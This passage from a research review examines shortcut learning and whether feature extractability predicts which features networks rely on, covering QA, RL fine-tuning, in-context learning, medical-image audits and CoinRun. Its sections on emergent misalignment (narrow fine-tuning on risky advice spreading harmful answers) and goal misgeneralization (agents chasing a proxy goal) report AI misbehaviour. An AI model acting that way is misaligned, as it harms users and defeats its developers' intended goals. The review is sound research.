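One study of question answering seems to contradict Lovering and colleagues. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to find answers in a passage. Three shortcuts worked for every training question: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence that best matched the question's wording, or choosing the only phrase of the right type, such as the only date.

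The models relied most on the first-sentence shortcut. Shinoda and colleagues measured how easy each shortcut was to learn by computing description lengths on data where only that shortcut worked. For BERT on one dataset, the first-sentence shortcut took 6,300 bits, compared with 12,200 for matching words and 11,800 for matching types. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the preferred shortcut had the shortest description, which fits the extractability hypothesis.

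BERT did equally well with and without the first-sentence shortcut once 70% of the training questions were counterexamples to it. For the two harder shortcuts, a gap remained at almost every proportion of counterexamples. In multiple-choice questions, the easier shortcut also needed fewer counterexamples (80% against 90%). These results were surprising because Lovering and colleagues had found that easier shortcuts needed more.

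The two studies defined success differently, which may explain the conflict. Lovering and colleagues looked for nearly perfect answers overall, while Shinoda and colleagues looked for equal scores on questions where a shortcut worked and questions where it failed. But a question may be harder for any reader if the answer is in a sentence that shares few words with it, so the gap in scores could remain even if the model had stopped relying on word matching. An answer in the second sentence is probably not much harder to find than one in the first. Comparing words is also part of answering a question properly, so a good model should keep doing it regardless of the number of counterexamples.

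### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from rewards for the text it produces instead of from correct labels. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) adapted Lovering and colleagues' design to test whether the same preference appears in this setting. GPT-2 continued film reviews, and another model scored how positive the text was. Positive text earned a high reward if the prompt contained the core feature, and negative text earned one if it didn't.

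In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The core feature was a rating above 6, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating. Without counterexamples, GPT-2 received more reward on prompts with conflicting features when the core feature was relatively easy to extract. When the core feature was easiest to extract, GPT-2 did well on shortcut-only prompts without any counterexamples. It needed 1% counterexamples for a harder task involving the words "film" and "movie", 5% for the ratings task, and 50% for a task that involved counting spaces.

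The 50% figure probably doesn't mean that GPT-2 learned to count spaces. At that rate, three quarters of the training prompts called for negative text, including all the shortcut-only ones. A model that always wrote negatively would do well on shortcut-only prompts without using either feature. The reward for prompts with both features fell sharply, which leads Cruz and colleagues to suggest that GPT-2 did this.

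They also discarded runs in which GPT-2 earned a low reward on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that training had failed. This filter would keep a model that always wrote negatively, since negative text is correct for those prompts. It could also distort comparisons between tasks if training failed more often on the harder ones.

On core-only prompts, more counterexamples helped GPT-2 in the ratings task, and it did well from the start with the easiest core feature. In most of the other tasks, more counterexamples didn't reliably help. GPT-2 may have learned to write positively only when both features were present, which would have earned full reward throughout training.

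The experiment therefore supports a link between extractability and reliance on the shortcut, but it provides weaker evidence that counterexamples teach a model the core feature. It also covers only a few tasks and a small, old model, whereas reinforcement learning in current models involves much longer outputs and many more competing features.

### Preferences in prompts

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen labeled examples in which two features each matched the labels perfectly. In one case, the examples labeled 1 were positive film reviews and those labeled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. They tested the models on inputs such as positive restaurant reviews.

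The original GPT-3 and a version trained to follow instructions both relied much more on sentiment than on features such as topic, length or punctuation. When the task was to compare two texts, the original tended to use shallow features such as word overlap, while the instruction-trained version usually used the meaning. In a task about toxic comments, neither version clearly relied on one feature more than another.

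Si and colleagues didn't measure how extractable sentiment and punctuation were, so the models' preference for sentiment doesn't show that it is more available. The preference may also reflect how likely each task was in the models' training data. People often sort reviews into positive and negative, and almost never by whether they end in an exclamation mark. A person given the same sixteen examples would probably guess sentiment too.

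Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models toward the less obvious feature. When the two features conflicted, the instruction-trained version followed the less obvious one 30.5% of the time. Adding examples that contradicted the other feature raised this to 51.6%, while adding a short explanation after each example raised it to 64.3%. A prompt can therefore shift a preference by describing the task as well as by providing more evidence. Strong preferences were harder to change, and the model kept using sentiment even when instructed to use punctuation.

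These preferences may not carry over to fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models can generalize better from information in a prompt than from the same information in fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning generalized better when the data also included inferences the model had made in context. Rankings of features by availability should therefore also specify how the model learns.

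### Why narrow training can cause broad misalignment

A similar question arises when fine-tuning changes a model's behavior more widely than its developers intended. Training a chat model on insecure code or risky financial advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. A model can fit a training set of bad financial advice in at least two ways, by giving bad advice only about money or by giving bad advice about everything. If all the training questions are about money, both solutions fit the data equally well, as in Lovering and colleagues' datasets without counterexamples.

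The narrow solution seems harder to learn, because the model has to recognize the topic and change its behavior only on that topic. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Soligo and colleagues found that models reach the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. This resembles the extractability hypothesis, except that the competing options are behaviors instead of input features.

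Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested whether a different training schedule could lead a model to a less harmful solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell. They found no run that fit the training data at least as well as another run but gave clearly less harmful answers elsewhere. Apparent differences between runs shrank as they tested the models on more questions.

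We would expect this if the general solution is much easier to learn, but the evidence is limited. The schedules changed how the model moved through the possible solutions but didn't change which ones the data rewarded. Including good answers to questions about other topics would be the equivalent of adding counterexamples. The experiment also used only one dataset and trained only a small set of added weights, using LoRA. Training all the weights might give a different result.

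The ease of learning a "harmful" solution may explain only part of the broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones caused some too. Good chemistry answers are unlikely to teach a model to be harmful in general, so fine-tuning on them may instead have weakened the model's earlier safety training.

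Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the model's activations on each test question before fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation in how harmful its answers would be afterward. Their predictor shows which questions are likely to be affected, but it doesn't measure how easily the model could learn the general solution compared with the narrow one. A closer test of the extractability hypothesis would measure this before fine-tuning and check whether it predicts how far the misalignment spreads.

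## Predicting shortcuts before training

If networks favor available features, researchers should be able to predict some shortcuts before training a network. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Researchers can list the features that the network might use.
2. They can measure how available each feature is in advance.
3. When features are equally predictive, the network relies more on the ones that the measure ranks higher.
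4. The ranking survives training, even in large models.

If all four premises held, developers could look for features that are easier to extract than the core feature and fix the data before paying for a training run. Each premise holds in some experiments, but mostly in small networks with features the experimenters planted.

### An audit of medical images

Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, came close to testing the whole argument. Their task was to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in 7,387 photographs. For each attribute A of an image, such as the presence of a ruler, they computed two quantities:

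utility = I(A; Y)

detectability = I(Â; A | Y)

Y is the diagnosis, and Â is the prediction of a network fine-tuned to identify the attribute from the image. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable provides about another. Utility corresponds to predictivity, and detectability corresponds to availability.

The "| Y" means that detectability measures only how much the guess reveals about the attribute among images with the same diagnosis. To show why this matters, Pavlak and colleagues gave images random tags, which were more common for malignant lesions, and left the images themselves unchanged. A network could still predict the tags better than chance by recognizing malignancy, but their detectability was indistinguishable from zero.

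They then added real artifacts to the images, such as compression and noise, and trained a different type of network to diagnose the lesions. To measure its reliance on an artifact, they reversed the artifact's relationship to the diagnosis in the test images and recorded the fall in AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. Among artifacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger falls. The rank correlations (Kendall's τ) were between 0.72 and 0.80, so the rankings by detectability and by fall in AUC agreed on the order of roughly 86% to 90% of pairs.

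This is good evidence that a measure can forecast reliance and carry over from one architecture to another. But part of the correlation would appear even in an ideal classifier, because it can't use an artifact it can't detect. The measure also saturates. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 had a detectability of 1.0, and noise a tenth as strong had 0.997. Detectability reflects how accurately a network can read an attribute after fine-tuning, not how quickly it learns to, so it can't rank two features that are both easy to detect.

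Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, applied a similar audit to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions probably reveal which clinic or camera produced a photograph. Both were detectable even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. To estimate the possible harm, the researchers planted a fully visible artifact with the same utility. Reversing its relationship to the diagnosis lowered AUC by about 0.2. This drop is a rough worst case and doesn't show how much a network would rely on the year.

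### Features nobody listed

An audit of this kind can only test attributes that someone has recorded. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues found a shortcut in ImageNet that was missing from the usual lists of known shortcuts. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, apparently because the photographs came from carton manufacturers, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set have one.

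When Li and colleagues put a transparent watermark on every validation image, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Larger models and models with more pretraining data were usually less affected, but all those tested were affected to some degree. Versions of CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions collected from the web, still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. Some of the web data used to train CLIP models also contains watermarked cartons.

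A measure of availability would probably have ranked the watermark highly, but no one had thought to include it in the list of features to measure. No one can be sure that a list of features for photographs or text is complete, so an audit that finds no problems shows only that the listed features look safe.

### How well the measures track use

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks use the easier of two features when both predict the label perfectly. They measured difficulty by prediction depth, which is the earliest layer of a trained network after which an image's predicted label no longer changes. They predicted the label at each layer by comparing the image's activations with those of other images.

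They measured the average depth for several image collections separately, then stacked pairs of images, with the shortcut on top and the core feature below. After training a ResNet-18 on each combination, they blanked out the top half:

| Shortcut (average depth) | Core feature (average depth) | Accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digit (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 50.8% |
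| Airplane or car (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Airplane or car (6.8) | Digit (2.2) | 99.5% |
| White patch (1.1) | Digit (2.2) | 68.8% |

The networks used the core feature when it was easier than the shortcut. When the shortcut was easier, they mostly failed without it, though this result varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Murali and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier than the core feature. This is too strong as a general rule. Networks can also use a shortcut because it is more predictive, which the experiment couldn't show since it kept the two features equally predictive.

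The evidence from more natural photographs is weaker. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, the "shortcut labels" for Waterbirds and CelebA had higher availability than the true labels, but the researchers chose the shortcut labels by hand after looking at a trained network's outputs.

On Waterbirds, the shortcut label differs from the true label only for waterbirds on land. The networks classified 47.2% of those correctly. If this figure had been above 50%, the same procedure would have made the two labels identical. The networks' test predictions matched the shortcut label about 83% of the time and the true label about 82% of the time.

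The differences in availability were small too. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the average gap over five runs was 0.015 ± 0.045 on Waterbirds and 0.020 ± 0.016 on CelebA. Those gaps were measured at the 1,000th weight update, which on Waterbirds is after about 27 passes through the data. The network had already learned a good deal by then, so they can't count as a forecast. The gap was much clearer on Colored MNIST, at 0.098 ± 0.013, where the researchers defined the shortcut by color alone.

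Probes can help rank features before training, but they can't confirm the prediction afterward, because they also detect features that the network doesn't use. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), for example, researchers colored pictures of clothes at random, and a probe could still read the color from the trained network.

### When training changes the ranking

Availability depends on the architecture and the training history, so a forecast made for one network may fail for another. The measurement should therefore use the architecture and starting weights that developers plan to train. In the experiment with cats and dogs, a measurement on an untrained network would have predicted the wrong feature for the pretrained one. Developers of large models can measure availability after pretraining and before fine-tuning, but this doesn't help them forecast what the model will learn during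 pretraining.

Even with the starting weights fixed, training settings can change which features a network uses. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tracked individual units during training. At a high learning rate, units that responded mainly to the class tended to keep doing so, while those that responded mainly to the shortcut often changed. On Colored MNIST, large updates repeatedly reversed a unit's growing use of color, presumably after the network misclassified digits with unusual colors. A high learning rate can therefore weaken a shortcut that was easy to learn at first. The amount of training data can also change which feature the network relies on, as the compression account predicts.

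### A procedure, with invented numbers

In spite of these problems, the argument suggests a practical procedure:

1. List the candidate features, including properties of how people collected the data.
2. Estimate each feature's predictivity on the training set.
3. Measure each feature's availability on the network as it will be when training starts, using examples in which the features are uncorrelated.
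4. Flag features that are easier than the core feature but less predictive.
5. Train the network and run conflict tests on the flagged features.

Suppose a company wants a pretrained network to detect bruised apples in photographs. All the numbers in this example are invented. Availability is the number of bits a probe needs to learn to read the feature, so lower means easier:

| Feature | Predictivity | Bits to learn |
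|---|---|---|
| Visible bruise | 97% | 600 |
| Color of the conveyor belt | 90% | 120 |
| Camera's noise pattern | 70% | 950 |
| Sticker on the apple | 55% | 90 |

The belt color is the main concern because it is much easier than the bruise and nearly as predictive. The sticker is even easier but barely predicts bruising. The noise pattern is harder and less predictive than the bruise, so the procedure doesn't flag it.

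The compression account adds a rough threshold. Relying on the belt instead of the bruise takes about 0.27 more bits per photograph, but learning the bruise takes 480 more bits. The network should therefore use the bruise if it is trained on more than about 1,750 photographs. With 1,000, it should use the belt.

The company then trains the network on 1,000 photographs and tests it on 200 in which the bruise and the belt indicate different answers. If the features' errors are independent, the best classifier would follow the bruise every time, even if the other three features all indicated the opposite answer. If the network follows the belt in 140 of the 200 cases, the forecast was right, and the company should photograph more bruised and sound apples on both belts.

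The procedure won't flag a shortcut, such as color in Colored MNIST, that predicts the training labels better than the core feature does. Someone who knows the task has to decide whether a predictive feature is legitimate. Drenkow and colleagues make the same point about their audit.

### Signs early in training

Developers can also start training and see which features the network learns first. This detects shortcuts rather than predicting them, but it doesn't require a complete list of features.

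Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyzed the early training of a wide two-layer network. Each example contains a core feature and a shortcut feature, represented by perpendicular vectors. For two equally common classes, their formulas give

shortcut's contribution / core feature's contribution = (2p − 1) · |v_s|² / |v_c|²

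Here p is the shortcut's predictivity, and |v_s| and |v_c| are the lengths of the two vectors. The shortcut dominates early training if its vector is more than 1.05 times as long as the other at a predictivity of 95%, or more than 1.41 times as long at 75%. The formula shows how availability and predictivity trade off at the start of training, but nobody knows these lengths for features such as a bird and a forest.

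The shortcut also pushes the network's outputs apart within each class. The output for a waterbird on water moves quickly toward "waterbird", while the output for a waterbird on land moves toward "landbird". Yang and colleagues therefore group the training examples by the network's outputs after one or two passes through the data, then train on the small groups more often. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 62.6% to 91.6%. They used a validation set with known groups to choose when to group the examples.

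Their method also found a shortcut that nobody had listed. In a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, a network misclassified many frogs as insects. One of the groups from the eighth pass showed insects on green leaves. The network was still using the leaves at the end of training.

Murali and colleagues look for images with a low prediction depth, meaning that the network classifies them in its early layers. They trained a 121-layer network to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat this condition by inserting a chest drain, so a visible drain is a sign that the patient has already been diagnosed. After one pass through the data, many images had prediction depths of about 4 or 40, which seemed suspiciously shallow for a task that radiologists find hard. A method that highlights the parts of an image that influence the network picked out drains and other irrelevant objects.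 The trained network had an AUC of 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they didn't.

The theory gives this approach some support. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, the shortcut grows exponentially in the first phase. The analysis of this phase doesn't require exceptions to be extremely rare, though the later suppression of the core feature does.

However, networks learn easy core features early too, so early learning alone doesn't show that a feature is a shortcut. A network that sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones, for example, should learn color almost immediately and in its first few layers. Early learning is a useful warning only when someone has reason to think the task should be harder.

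### When one shortcut hides another

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts for telling city cars from country cars. The background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the car in 95% of the training images. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the background, the object, or both don't match the car. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group, needs labels for the shortcuts it is meant to correct.

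| Training method | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 5.3 | 3.1 | 8.9 |

Correcting one shortcut, either the background or the object, more than doubled the loss from the other. A plausible reason is that the network switched to the next easiest feature once the first stopped being useful. If so, ranking all the features by availability could help predict which one the network will use next. After fixing a shortcut, developers should repeat the conflict tests on the others.

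The results for ordinary training also show that testing one feature at a time can understate a network's reliance on shortcuts. The separate losses add up to 26.5 points, but the network lost 69.2 when both shortcuts were wrong. When only one was wrong, the other still pointed to the right answer and hid much of the network's reliance on the wrong one.

Early detection can also fail when a dataset contains several shortcuts. After one pass through UrbanCars, the network's answers matched the background shortcut 82.6% of the time and the object shortcut 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Some methods treat the examples that a partly trained network gets wrong as exceptions to the shortcut. One of them, Just Train Twice, reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object when it used the network from the first pass. With the network from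 the second pass, it did the opposite. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem on UrbanCars by separating the examples into several groups.

The NTK measure failed in a similar way on the Waterbirds images with smaller birds. Early in training, the network tended to call everything a landbird, which hid the background's later influence. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* suggests that the background eventually mattered more because it was more predictive, at 95% compared with 78% for always answering "landbird".

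### Goals that an agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. If two goals would earn the same reward throughout training, the agent may adopt the one its designers didn't intend. If it then competently pursues that goal in a new environment, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralization.

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin as a conflict test between "go to the coin" and "go right". The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

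Both goals were equally good in training, so this resembles the experiments with two perfectly predictive features. In hindsight, "go right" looks easier because the agent doesn't have to recognize the coin. But these experiments don't show that a measurement of availability could have predicted which goal the agents followed.

The conflict test also needs a baseline, because an agent can pick up a coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

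Varying the coin's position reduces the problem. In the 2021 experiments, agents went for the coin more often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over just the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. Moving the coin makes "go to the end" a less reliable way to earn the reward, so these results show the effect of predictivity. They also suggest that fairly limited variation can be enough to prevent the shortcut, at least in a simple game.

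*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer to testing availability. Earlier maze experiments had found that agents preferred objects that matched the training goal's color over ones that matched its shape. One explanation, based on Scimeca and colleagues' work on image classifiers, is that color is directly visible while the agent has to learn to recognize shape. But the paper found that changing only the random seed could switch an agent's preference from color to shape.

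The paper traces this to the color channel the agent learned to use to detect its goal. A screen represents each color as a mixture of red, green and blue. A yellow object is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent could learn to find it through either one. An agent that uses the red channel may also respond to a red object, while one that uses the green channel won't. The two agents behave the same in training but may choose differently later.

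A forecast that ranks color above shape may be right on average and still be wrong for a particular agent. It may also compare the wrong features, since the agents used a single channel rather than "color" as a person would understand it. A finer list of features might have included the channels, but if two channels are equally available, no ranking can predict which one an agent will use.

### What a test on a large model would need

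In a convincing test, researchers would write down, before fine-tuning a large model, which feature or goal they expect it to follow. They would measure availability on the pretrained model and wouldn't change the list of features after seeing the results. They would also need many pairs of features to distinguish accurate forecasts from lucky guesses. Someone guessing at random between two features would be right in at least 15 of 20 independent cases only about 2% of the time.

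The feature pairs should include cases where the easier feature is less predictive, with enough variation to find where the model switches from one feature to the other. Otherwise a forecaster could do well by always choosing the more predictive feature. Forecasts based on availability have to be more accurate than that rule, and also more accurate than forecasts based on simple alternatives, such as how often the feature appears in pretraining data.

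Researchers would have to repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds and report how often the model relied on each feature. If the seed decides the outcome, the best possible forecast is a probability. Testing models of several sizes would show whether a ranking measured on a small model still holds for a larger one. If it does, forecasts would take much less compute.

Testing such predictions for goals would require situations where the intended goal and the easier proxy call for different actions, and an agent capable of both. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin, for example, may not have learned to turn back. Researchers would also need to estimate how often an agent that isn't pursuing the intended goal would achieve it by accident. None of the CoinRun or maze experiments combine such a test with an availability measurement made in advance, and their agents are far simpler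 than a large language model.
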